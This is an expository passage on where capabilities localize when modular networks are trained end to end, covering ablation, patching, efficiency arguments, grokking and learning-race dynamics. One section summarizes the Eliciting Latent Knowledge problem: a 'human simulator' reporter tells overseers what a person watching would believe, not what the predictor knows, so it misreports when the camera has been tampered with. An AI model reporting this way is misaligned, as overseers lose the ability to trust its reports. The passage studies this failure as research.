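# Predicting where capabilities localize when modular networks are trained end to end

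## What does it mean for a skill to sit in one component, and how can one tell?

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Large networks usually consist of components, often called modules, that have their own parameters and defined inputs and outputs. A language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, may contain dozens of layers and thousands of small sub-networks. When engineers train all of these as one system, they don't assign skills to particular components. Where grammar, arithmetic and factual recall end up depends on the architecture, the data and the course of training. People often expect a skill to develop in the component that can perform it most efficiently. Testing that expectation requires a way to determine where a skill is, which is harder than it may seem.

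### One loss for the whole system

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters by a small step to lower it. End-to-end training uses one loss, measured at the final output, and no component has a target of its own.

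A toy case shows what follows from this. Let components A and B receive the same input x, let the network's output be the sum A(x) + B(x), and let the loss be half the squared distance from a target t. The gradient for a parameter a inside A is then

(A(x) + B(x) − t) · ∂A(x)/∂a

and the gradient for any parameter inside B begins with the same bracket. The bracket is the error that the system as a whole still makes. If A already produces t and B produces nothing, the bracket is zero and B's parameters stay where they are. The bracket is also zero if each supplies half of t, or if A overshoots and B corrects it. The loss is equally low in all these cases, and nothing in it favors a tidy division of labor over an untidy one.

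Most of the evidence on how such divisions come about is from four kinds of system. The simplest consists of two or more sub-networks of the same design that learn a task with natural parts. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) joined two sub-networks of 100 neurons each by a variable number of connections and gave each its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct output was one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each sub-network could in principle recognize its own digit and pass on a single bit, but it may not do so, because separate architecture does not guarantee that modules acquire meaningful roles (*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, 2026).

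A mixture of experts is a layer, common in large language models, that holds many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and uses only a few at a time. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token a small network, the router, computes a score for every expert and picks a few on the strength of those scores. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, the output of a layer with N experts is

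y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight, positive for the experts that the router picks and zero for the rest. Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of its experts for each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6%. Router and experts learn together, so the assignment of tokens to experts is itself a product of training.

Hybrid models interleave attention layers and recurrent layers, both of which can carry information forward through a text. An attention layer compares each position with all earlier positions and copies information directly from them, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it token by token, which takes less computation but loses detail. (Some hybrids use attention over a short local window instead of recurrence.) A skill such as retrieval, which means finding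 an exact item earlier in the input and reproducing it, could therefore develop in either kind of layer. Researchers have mostly looked for it by disabling one kind and testing what fails.

In an encoder-decoder, the encoder compresses the input into a latent code, and the decoder produces the output from that code. How much of the work each component does is an open question. The more the decoder has learned about what sentences usually look like, the less information it needs from the code.

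### Necessity, sufficiency and specialization

Localization is the degree to which a skill depends on one component and not on the others. It has two sides: the skill fails without the component (necessity), and the component supports the skill alone (sufficiency). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, give a score for each. With M for average performance on the skill and S for the component,

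necessity = 1 − M(S disabled) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(all but S disabled) / M(intact)

Disabling a component here means replacing its output with a reference value, such as its output on another input. A skill sits clearly in S if both scores are near 1. The survey adds a specificity score, which divides the effect of disabling S on that skill by the sum of its effects on that skill and a set of control skills. This score helps distinguish components that a particular skill needs from those that every skill needs. For example, arithmetic needs the layer that takes in the text, but one would not say that arithmetic sits there, because every other skill needs that layer too.

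According to Barez and colleagues, the group of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in that behavior.

Specialization is the related property of a component that does one part of the work and little of the rest. To measure it, Béna and Goodman subtract a sub-network's accuracy on the other digit from its accuracy on its own digit, then divide by the sum of the two accuracies. A sub-network with 95% accuracy on its own digit and 10%, which is chance, on the other scores 0.81, and one that is equally good at both scores zero. Components can be specialized without the skill being localized, as when two components both do nothing but addition. Skills can also be localized without any component being specialized, as when a single component does everything.

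### Information that is present but idle

In a mixture of experts, the easiest measurement is to count which tokens the router sends to each expert. But bracket-closing may not sit in one expert even if that expert receives nearly all closing brackets. Herbst and colleagues point out that being selected by the router only allows an expert to process a token. The expert's output may still be close to zero, so one has to look at what it adds to the model's internal state. A count also doesn't show whether another expert would have done just as well.

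Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, on the activations of any component to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its first hidden unit computes i + j, its second i + j + k, and its third k. The output is a copy of the second unit and doesn't depend on the others. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, yet deleting that unit would never change the output.

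A probe's accuracy may also come partly from the probe's own training. Béna and Goodman found that a newly trained readout could recognize digits very well from sub-networks with random recurrent weights, because the full internal state still held so much of the original image. They had to pass that state through a bottleneck of five neurons for the measurement to reflect the sub-networks' training. A common safeguard is the control task, in which one trains the same probe on arbitrary labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

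Bracket matching shows how little a network may rely on information that a probe can read from it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the attention-based design behind most language models, to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the depth of the nesting and how far apart two brackets were in it. Removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and removing a low-dimensional encoding of distance barely reduced it. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further interventions indicated, however, that depth and distance help to compute where the link points. The task also depends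 on a single matching token, which may make the result sharper. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model with 14 billion parameters, where a probe had perfect accuracy on a test of syntax and the model's own answers were 79% accurate.

### Removing components

Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a component for a skill. The experimenter silences the component and records which skills fail. Silencing can mean replacing the component's output with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on an unrelated input. The method works well when a skill sits in one component. The table shows invented accuracies, in percent, for three networks on a test with five possible answers, where guessing gives 20%.

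| How the skill is arranged | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone performs it | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| A and B each perform a step that it needs | 90 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A and B can each perform all of it | 90 | 88 | 89 | 20 |

In the last network, A has a necessity score of 1 − 88/90, about 0.02, and B has a score of about 0.01. An experimenter who removed one component at a time would report that neither matters. But removing both eliminates the skill and lowers performance by 70 points, compared with a total of 3 points for the two separate losses, because A and B each hold a copy of the skill.

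*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) found networks that had learned the same addition twice in separate weights. Removing components in combination can reveal redundancy that single removals miss, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer with 64 experts has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. A joint ablation also needs a control, because removing enough of any network will break it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the removal of random components of the same total size.

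Ablations are even harder to interpret in language models, because the rest of the network reacts to them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, silenced attention layers one at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. Later layers changed their output in response, and at middle depths these changes reversed about 70% of the drop that the ablation caused in the predicted word's score. Dropout, a technique that silences random parts of a network during training, cannot be the cause, because the model was trained without it.

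Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and measured how much the rest of the model compensated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Across several model families, self-repair was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization alone, which rescales the internal state and so amplifies whatever remains after the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism.

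It is natural to picture a backup that switches on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for something else. They varied the signal in one or two key neurons by degrees, from normal strength (λ = 1) through absence (λ = 0) to full reversal (λ = −1), and measured what each of 81 downstream units contributed to a true-or-false answer. The contributions followed straight lines,

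contribution = own + γλ

with a slope γ reliably different from zero in 68 cases and negative in 52 of those. A unit with a negative slope pushes against the signal in the intact network too. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer and such a counterweight subtracts 0.4 in proportion. Removing the head then removes the opposition as well, and the net loss is 0.6. It looks as if something had stepped in, but no second copy of the skill exists. The tally of 52 holds only for these units, which the researchers had picked because their weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsity. The mechanism matters for localization all the same, because a true backup is a second home for the skill and a counterweight is not. On this account the usual ways of silencing a component are also different, uncontrolled doses on the λ scale, so two laboratories can ablate the same component and obtain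 different necessity scores.

### Patching and masks

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this, using "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted prompt, which differ only in the landmark. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, and tests whether the activation is necessary for the correct answer. Denoising copies an activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one, and tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore that answer.

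Noising and denoising each miss cases that the other catches. In the third network of the table, noising A or B alone changes almost nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer, which reveals both copies. When A and B each perform a needed step, noising finds both, but denoising one alone restores nothing because the other is still wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that even an automated search that denoises components one after another recovers at most part of such a pair. Denoising can also overstate the role of a component late in the network. That component has already received the correct output of everything before it, so patching it restores its predecessors' work along with its own. A patched activation may also not fit the run that receives it, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises combining patching with ablation and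 with control patches of unrelated states.

Learned weight masks work at the level of single parameters. Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network and give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. They then train only these probabilities on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight kept. The weights whose final probability exceeds one half form a sub-network that performs the subtask. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights and shows whether the subtask needed them. Because the penalty discourages duplicates, the mask tends to keep only one copy of a skill that the network holds twice. Only the inverted mask reveals the other copy, because the skill survives when the first is removed. Masks share a weakness with probes, since training a mask is itself a search for something that works. Béna and Goodman caution that masks can find high-performing sub-networks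 even in networks with random weights. They checked that masks did substantially better on trained networks.

### Which copy gets which part

Even if all these measurements worked perfectly, we could not predict which of several identical modules would acquire a skill. Suppose we swap all the parameters of two identically designed experts in a mixture of experts, along with the router's parameters for them. The layer now sums the same terms in a different order, so the network's function and loss are unchanged. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes the same invariance for the neurons within a hidden layer. The gradients are swapped too, so every possible training run has a counterpart in which the two experts have traded roles. If both experts draw their random starting values from the same distribution, the two runs are equally probable. Therefore,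 if exactly one of N identical experts acquires a skill, each has a 1/N chance of being that expert. No argument about efficiency can improve on that figure, because every expert could perform the skill equally efficiently.

One can hope to predict how skills divide among similar modules, for example whether computer code and ordinary prose go to different experts. Which expert gets which is decided by chance, because two modules with identical connections can only diverge if their starting values differ. Otherwise they would receive identical gradients and remain copies of each other. Modules that differ in size, kind or input are no longer interchangeable. Béna and Goodman's sub-networks share a design, but each sees only its own digit directly, so one can say in advance which sub-network ought to recognize which digit.

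Interchangeability also means that researchers have to match experts by what they do before averaging across training runs. If expert 1 takes code and expert 2 takes prose in half of the runs, and the reverse happens in the other half, an average by expert number shows each handling half the code, as if neither had specialized, even though the division was complete in every run.

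## What is the efficiency argument, and what would it need to be true?

The efficiency argument predicts where a skill will go from what the skill costs in each place. For two components A and B it runs as follows:

1. A and B can both perform the skill, and A can do so at lower cost.
2. Training favors cheaper solutions.
3. Therefore the skill ends up in A.

Designers of hybrid models rely on something like the efficiency argument. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended division of labor, in which attention layers handle retrieval over long distances and recurrent layers handle short-distance patterns. No term in the loss enforces this division, but designers expect each kind of layer to learn the tasks it is suited to.

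The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. The first premise has to be about the same quantity that training reduces. The arrangement of the whole network that minimizes this quantity has to put the skill in a single component. Gradient descent also has to reach that arrangement, and not stop at one that performs equally well but where the quantity is higher. A network with four weights shows how each condition can fail.

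### Four kinds of cost

Suppose a network's output is the sum of the outputs of three components, and the skill is to output 3x for an input x. Component A multiplies x by one weight, a. Component B multiplies x by two weights in sequence, b₁ and b₂. Component C has one weight but never receives x, so it can't perform the skill. A can perform it alone with a = 3. B can perform it alone with any two weights whose product is 3, and the smallest such pair is √3 and √3, or about 1.732 each.

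| Kind of cost | A alone | B alone | Does an ordinary loss charge for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used | 1 | 2 | No |
| Squared weight norm (sum of the squared weights) | 9 | 6 | Only with weight decay |
| Description length (bits needed to write the weights down) | Short: 3 | Longer: 1.732… twice | No |
| Computation at run time | 1 multiplication | 2 multiplications | No |

A is more efficient by three measures and B by one. B also has a short description if its weights are 1 and 3, but then its squared norm is 10. So norm and description length can conflict even within one component.

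Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) show the same conflict in trained networks in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 is short (1/10) while the smaller number 0.02234 is long (1117/50,000). They started an evolutionary search from networks that already modeled simple formal languages perfectly. For well-matched parentheses, the starting network took 113 bits to describe. Searching with a penalty on description length kept it at 113 bits, while a penalty on squared weights led to a network of 1,140 bits with a test error 10.7% above the optimum. The comparison favors description length because an earlier search with that same objective had found the starting network. Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect solutions, whether it penalized weight size or used no penalty.

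A theoretical result points in the other direction. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store weights at a fixed precision. If K is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, the smallest weight norm of any such network that computes it approaches K / log₂K, in suitable units, as K grows. At a global optimum, then, a smaller norm corresponds to a shorter program. The proof covers only global optima, and gradient descent may never reach one.

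### What the loss charges for

With weight decay, training minimizes

prediction error + (α/2) · (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. (Some optimizers shrink the weights directly at each step, to similar effect.) Norm is the only one of the four costs in this formula. Description length would be hard to add, because small changes to a weight make its description jump between short and long. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the resulting loss surface, which is too irregular for gradient methods.

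The number of parameters can matter indirectly. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm from the algorithm's length when rewritten in a programming language. He finds it plausible that training favors solutions that use few parameters, because they free the rest for other uses. This applies to localization only if parameters are scarce and the component has something else useful to do with them. If A has plenty of spare capacity, saving some of it does not reduce error.

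An ordinary loss does not penalize computation. An attention layer performs all its multiplications on every text, whether or not its output contributes to the prediction, so moving a skill out of it saves no computation. Large language models show little sign of using computation sparingly. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps, and do not use the extra layers for more complex operations. An engineer may install recurrent layers because they take little computation to run, but training with an ordinary loss does not favor using them for that reason.

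A penalty on weights could still penalize computation indirectly. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) defines a weighted sum of parameter sizes for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The weighting reflects how strongly each parameter affects the network's output. A low value guarantees that a small circuit of logic gates can approximate the network, although that circuit may be as large as the square of the smallest possible one. Ordinary weight decay doesn't use this weighting. Even with it, the amount of computation and the description length would differ for a short program that runs for a long time, such as a brief loop repeated a million times.

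### Feasible, cheap and fast

Predictions of where the skill of outputting 3x will localize differ depending on whether they are based on feasibility, weight norm or learning speed. A and B can both produce this output, but C can't. B can do it with a smaller weight norm than A, but A learns faster. If all weights start at 0.01, the first gradient on a is a hundred times the first gradient on b₁, because the gradient on b₁ is proportional to b₂, which is also 0.01. Without weight decay, A supplies about 99% of the output by the time the error reaches zero, and nothing then moves the skill to B.

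A little weight decay slowly shifts the output toward B, but the same penalty that favors B also leaves a third of the skill in A. The squared norm is smallest when A supplies 1x and B supplies 2x. It is then 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, compared with 6 for B alone. If A and B were both chains of three or more weights, the first bit of output from an idle chain would add more norm than it saved in the other, so a skill that had settled in the chain needing more norm could stay there indefinitely.

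Retrieval in hybrid models is a real example. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that in four hybrids, recurrent layers placed after the last attention layer could look up a fact in their own memory, so both kinds of layer can do retrieval. Attention retrieves more precisely, but in the small hybrids that Shen and colleagues trained, the recurrent layers learned retrieval faster and ended up doing most of it.

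### A cost argument that passed tests

The best-tested efficiency argument is about grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only after much more training gets new ones right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two circuits, or internal mechanisms, in the same network, one that memorizes the examples and one that computes the answers. Both fit the training data, so prediction error alone hardly distinguishes them.

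In this argument, a circuit is more efficient if it needs less parameter norm to produce a given logit, the raw score that the network assigns to an answer. Larger logits for right answers keep lowering the prediction error, while weight decay penalizes the norm needed to produce them. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. The delay before generalization also depends on how fast each circuit is learned. In a simulation with two hard-coded circuits, the delay appeared when the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When both circuits were learned equally fast, the test loss fell from the start. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

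The theory also says when the balance should tip. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, so its cost should rise with the size of the dataset, while the cost of a generalizing circuit should stay constant. Below some critical size, memorizing is cheaper. Varma and colleagues tested this with small transformers that added two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113:

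- Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed more norm for the same logit as the dataset grew. Networks that only generalized did not.
- Networks that had reached 100% test accuracy fell back to near zero when training continued on a small enough subset. The researchers call this ungrokking, and it set in abruptly as the subset shrank.
- The strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy after ungrokking. That is what one would expect if relative cost picks the winner and the size of the charge affects only the timing.
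- Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, as if the two circuits were evenly matched. The theory allowed for this outcome but did not require it.

This is good evidence that training can replace a solution learned early with a more efficient one. It is weaker evidence about localization, because the two circuits share one network and the experiments did not test which component held either of them. Varma and colleagues also note that norm is only one constraint on training, and that grokking occurs without weight decay, which their account does not explain. They suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay.

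Later work widened that gap. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which networks grokked modular addition without weight decay while their norm increased. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, induced grokking with penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights, and the ordinary norm often grew as the network generalized. Their results fit a broader efficiency argument, in which efficiency means keeping the penalized quantity low, whether or not that quantity is the norm. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) proposes instead that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its outputs.

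In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a network on 20% of the examples for one modulus, which was too few for it to generalize by itself. It did generalize when they also trained it to match the outputs of a network that had already grokked another modulus, even though they used no weight decay and its weight norm rose. They argue that this refutes explanations based on norm. But the efficiency account only covers cases where memorizing and generalizing fit the training objective equally well, and that may not hold when the objective includes matching the other network's outputs.

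In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the total weight norm at a chosen level throughout training. Networks grokked at every level tested in the main range, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. Raising the level by 10% of the norm at which networks normally grok roughly doubled the delay. Total norm thus controls when grokking happens and is not a threshold that the network must reach. The relative efficiency of the two circuits could still determine which one dominates, since the more efficient circuit yields larger logits at a fixed total norm.

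### A reporter attached to a predictor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, apply efficiency arguments to a component that people would add on purpose. In their example, a predictor forecasts what a security camera in a vault will show. Engineers attach a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label only cases that people understand, and two kinds of reporter fit those labels equally well. The direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it gives the wrong answer when someone has tampered with the camera convincingly.

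Because both have the same loss on the training data, Christiano and colleagues ask whether an added penalty could favor the translator. They try several, and construct a counterexample to each:

- **Complexity.** The translator needs only a mapping for each concept, while the simulator needs an entire model of human reasoning. But the simulator's complexity is fixed, and the translator's grows with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, translation is the more complex of the two.
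- **Computation time.** The translator can look up an answer that the simulator has to infer. But if the inferences in the training questions are easy, the simulator's cost is again fixed while the translator's grows. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.
- **Dependence on late results.** The simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, so one could charge for reading late results. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is, and a bad reporter can answer early.

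The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds a reporter that uses the predictor's state only as a random seed for picking one of the situations compatible with the video. Where simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, this reporter is also much simpler and faster than translation.

These worst-case thought experiments show how fragile a ranking of reporters by efficiency can be, but not which reporter training would usually produce. As in grokking, one option needs a fixed amount of resources and the other needs a growing amount, so the ranking reverses at some size, and a prediction made on one side of that point fails on the other. A related practical problem is that when a language model describes another model's activations, good answers alone don't show that it reads them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that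 on some tasks these descriptions add nothing beyond what the describing model can get from the original input.

### Predictions that could fail

To be testable, the efficiency argument must specify which resource matters and which term in the loss penalizes using it. If efficiency determines where a skill localizes, a component that begins with an advantage should eventually lose the skill to one that uses less of that resource, and removing the penalty should remove the preference for the more efficient component. If the skill stays with whichever component had the head start, learning speed determined where it localized.

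When sub-networks have the same design, the efficiency argument can't predict which one will learn a given capability, but it does predict how the work will be grouped. Under weight decay, a network that needs the same operation for two parts of a task should learn it once and use it for both. Two full copies that survive long training would count against the argument, so the duplicate addition circuits that Csordás and colleagues found are a reason to doubt it.

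In a mixture of experts, tokens that need the same computation should go to the same expert, because storing that computation twice increases the weight norm. The prediction fails if researchers can reroute such tokens to another expert without reducing accuracy. When experts differ in size, easy tokens should go to the small ones only if the training loss penalizes expert size. If they go there without such a penalty, something other than efficiency must be the reason.

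For hybrid models, the answer depends on the skill. Retrieval should need attention when an item is too long for a recurrent layer's fixed-size summary, but only because the recurrent layer can't hold the item, so this case doesn't test the efficiency argument. A test needs items that both kinds of layer can retrieve. If attention retrieves these items over long distances with less error or less norm, then silencing attention after long training should destroy that retrieval, and silencing recurrence should do little harm. The opposite result would refute the prediction. Recurrence takes little compute to run, but that doesn't support a prediction here because the loss doesn't include compute.

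When an encoder-decoder's loss penalizes information in the latent code, the decoder should supply whatever it can predict without the code, and the code should carry only the rest. Evidence against this prediction would be a code that repeats what the decoder could infer, or a decoder that does not use the code even though using it would lower the error by more than the penalty.

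## How does gradient descent settle which of two able components learns a skill?

When two components can both perform a skill and the loss measures only prediction error, the loss is the same whichever one learns the skill. But once one component removes some of the error, the other can no longer learn from that error, so how they divide the skill depends on how quickly each one learns. In very simple networks, one can calculate that division exactly.

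### Two pathways, one remaining error

Suppose two parallel pathways receive the same input and the network adds their outputs. Pathway 1 multiplies the input by w₁, pathway 2 multiplies it by w₂, and the task is to multiply it by s. Both pathways learn from the same remaining error, s − w₁ − w₂. If each pathway is a single weight, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

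dw₁/dt = r₁(s − w₁ − w₂)

dw₂/dt = r₂(s − w₁ − w₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the pathways' learning rates. The error is the same in both lines, so pathway 1 always gains r₁/r₂ times as much as pathway 2. Let s = 1, let pathway 1 learn twice as fast, and start both near zero. Learning stops when the error reaches zero, with w₁ at about 0.67 and w₂ at about 0.33. The faster pathway takes the larger share but not the whole skill.

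Now give each pathway two layers, so that its strength is the product of two weights. The gradient on either weight is proportional to the other, which means that a weak pathway learns slowly. If the two weights in each pathway are equal (a balanced pathway), the strengths follow

dwᵢ/dt = rᵢ wᵢ (s − w₁ − w₂)

with a factor of 2 absorbed into rᵢ. Each pathway now grows in proportion to its current strength, and an early lead compounds. With r₁ = 2r₂, pathway 1 grows by the square of the factor by which pathway 2 grows. If both start at 0.001, pathway 2 has grown about 31-fold when the error reaches zero and pathway 1 about 969-fold, a split of 97/3. If both start at 0.000001, pathway 2 grows about 1,000-fold and pathway 1 about a million-fold, and the split is 99.9/0.1. Smaller initial weights make the result more one-sided because the difference in speed has longer to act.

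If both pathways learn at the same rate, they grow by the same factor and keep their initial ratio, so starting strengths of 0.002 and 0.001 lead to a 67/33 split. A head start can make up for slower learning, but it has to be large. For an even split, the slower pathway must start 22 times higher than the faster one if the faster one starts at 0.001, and about 700 times higher if the faster one starts at 0.000001.

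These equations have no term for efficiency, but the faster pathway can also be the more efficient one. Suppose pathway 1 learns twice as fast because its input is twice as large. It then needs half the squared weight norm to produce the same output, so the efficiency argument and the race predict the same winner. If pathway 1 instead has twice the learning rate and the inputs are equal, both pathways need the same squared weight norm, but the split is still 97/3. An experiment can therefore separate the two explanations by varying only the learning rate, but not by varying the input.

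### Depth turns a small lead into a large one

For a balanced pathway with D layers, the growth rate is

dw/dt = D · r · w^(2 − 2/D) · (s − w₁ − w₂)

The exponent is 1 for two layers, 4/3 for three, and close to 2 for very many. When it exceeds 1, the stronger pathway grows faster relative to its size, so its lead widens even though the learning rates are equal. The table shows the final split between two pathways that start at 0.0011 and 0.0010, a 10% lead, with s = 1 and equal learning rates.

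| Layers in each pathway | Final split |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 |
| 2 | 52/48 |
| 3 | 67/33 |
| 4 | 85/15 |
| 10 | 98/2 |

When two pathways differ in depth, the shallower one has the advantage. At a strength of 0.001, a three-layer pathway grows about six times as fast as a seven-layer one.

These equations describe a single number, but they carry over to deep linear networks, which have many layers and no nonlinear step between them. The correlation between a dataset's inputs and targets splits into independent patterns, each linking a combination of input features to a combination of output features. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, which takes the place of s. Under suitable starting conditions, pathways compete to learn each pattern separately, and strong patterns are learned first. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which derived the dynamics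 for networks of any depth, measures speed in training steps and not in computation, since each step takes longer in a deep network. A pathway can therefore learn a pattern first and still need more computation to run.

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) extended this theory to parallel pathways and tested it on a small task in which eight objects each have some of fifteen properties. The two pathways had 1,000 units per layer. They shared the patterns roughly evenly when each had two layers, but with seven layers, each of the strongest patterns sat mostly in one pathway, and a different random start could put it in the other. Networks with ReLU or Tanh nonlinearities showed the same trend. The competition is separate for each pattern, so several patterns can go to the same pathway. Depth therefore makes a skill likely to end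 up in one pathway, but doesn't ensure that different skills end up in different pathways.

If a head start determines which pathway wins, delaying one pathway should change the winner. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) temporarily froze pathway B in a network with two identical four-layer pathways. When they froze it for the first 150 epochs (passes through the data), pathway A learned every pattern, and B did not recover its share afterwards. A freeze in the middle of training affected only the patterns that the network had not yet learned. A freeze from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference.

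In another run, they froze B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed A's ability to learn one of the patterns. Once unfrozen, B learned only that pattern. B had been able to learn all along, but A had already learned the other patterns, which left no error for B to learn from.

### The neural race

Most modular networks switch components on and off depending on the input, which linear networks can't do. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) adds gates that open or close parts of an otherwise linear network for each example. The researchers fix the gates in advance and train only the weights. Such a network can compute nonlinear functions because it applies different linear functions to different examples.

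The reduction replaces each weight matrix with a handful of strengths, one per pattern. For a single pattern, the strength B of one connection between layers changes at a rate proportional to

the sum, over all pathways through that connection, of (the product of the other strengths on the pathway) × (the error remaining at its end)

In this formula, learning is faster when the data that the pathway receives contains a stronger pattern. It is also faster when more pathways run through the same connection, because each pathway adds a term to the sum.

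Saxe and colleagues studied a network with M kinds of input and M kinds of output, giving M² possible tasks that all require the same underlying mapping. The network could use a separate hidden pathway for each task or one pathway for all of them. If P tasks share a pathway, its hidden weights learn at a rate proportional to P/M², and its input and output weights at a rate proportional to √P/M². For M = 10, sharing a pathway among all 100 tasks makes the hidden weights learn 100 times as fast as in a dedicated pathway, and the input and output weights 10 times as fast. When both kinds of pathway are trained in the same network, the shared one removes the error first.

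This advantage depends on how many of the combinations the network trains on. In simulations, networks reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the combinations, and they then performed the untrained ones too. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold in two image tasks, including one that combined 100 transformations of handwritten digits with 100 transformations of their labels, though they still supplied the gates in both. The shared solution also required small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights fit the training tasks just as well, but their internal features hardly changed, and they formed no shared representation and failed on untrained combinations.

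The neural race thus favors reusing a common operation, as the efficiency argument does, but it needs no penalty on weights. It also predicts exceptions, since an operation with only two uses is learned only slightly faster when shared. This may partly explain the duplicate addition circuits that Csordás and colleagues found.

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) applied the race to networks that set their own gates. A ReLU neuron passes on positive values and blocks negative ones, so it acts as a linear unit with a gate that its own weights control. One task in the paper had two solutions, because the first two inputs determined the answer through an exclusive-or rule (whether they differ) and the third input gave it directly as +Δ or −Δ. A gated network could use the third input with two pathways, or apply the exclusive-or rule with four pathways, one per example.

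They calculated that the four-pathway solution is faster to learn when Δ is below √(2/3), about 0.82. Networks with 128 ReLU neurons learned whichever solution was faster. A straight boundary is enough for any Δ above zero, yet the networks learned the more elaborate solution when Δ was below 0.82. Learning speed clearly mattered more than simplicity in this task, although the task had only four examples.

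The modules that learn fastest need not correspond to tasks either. In a second experiment, a ReLU network had to report an object's properties in three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. The network behaved like a gated network with one pathway active in all three contexts and three more pathways each active in two. A gated version with one pathway per context learned more slowly. With four and five contexts, the context pathways were each active in all contexts but one. Each neuron took part in several contexts because that let it learn from more examples.

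### How initialization decides specialization

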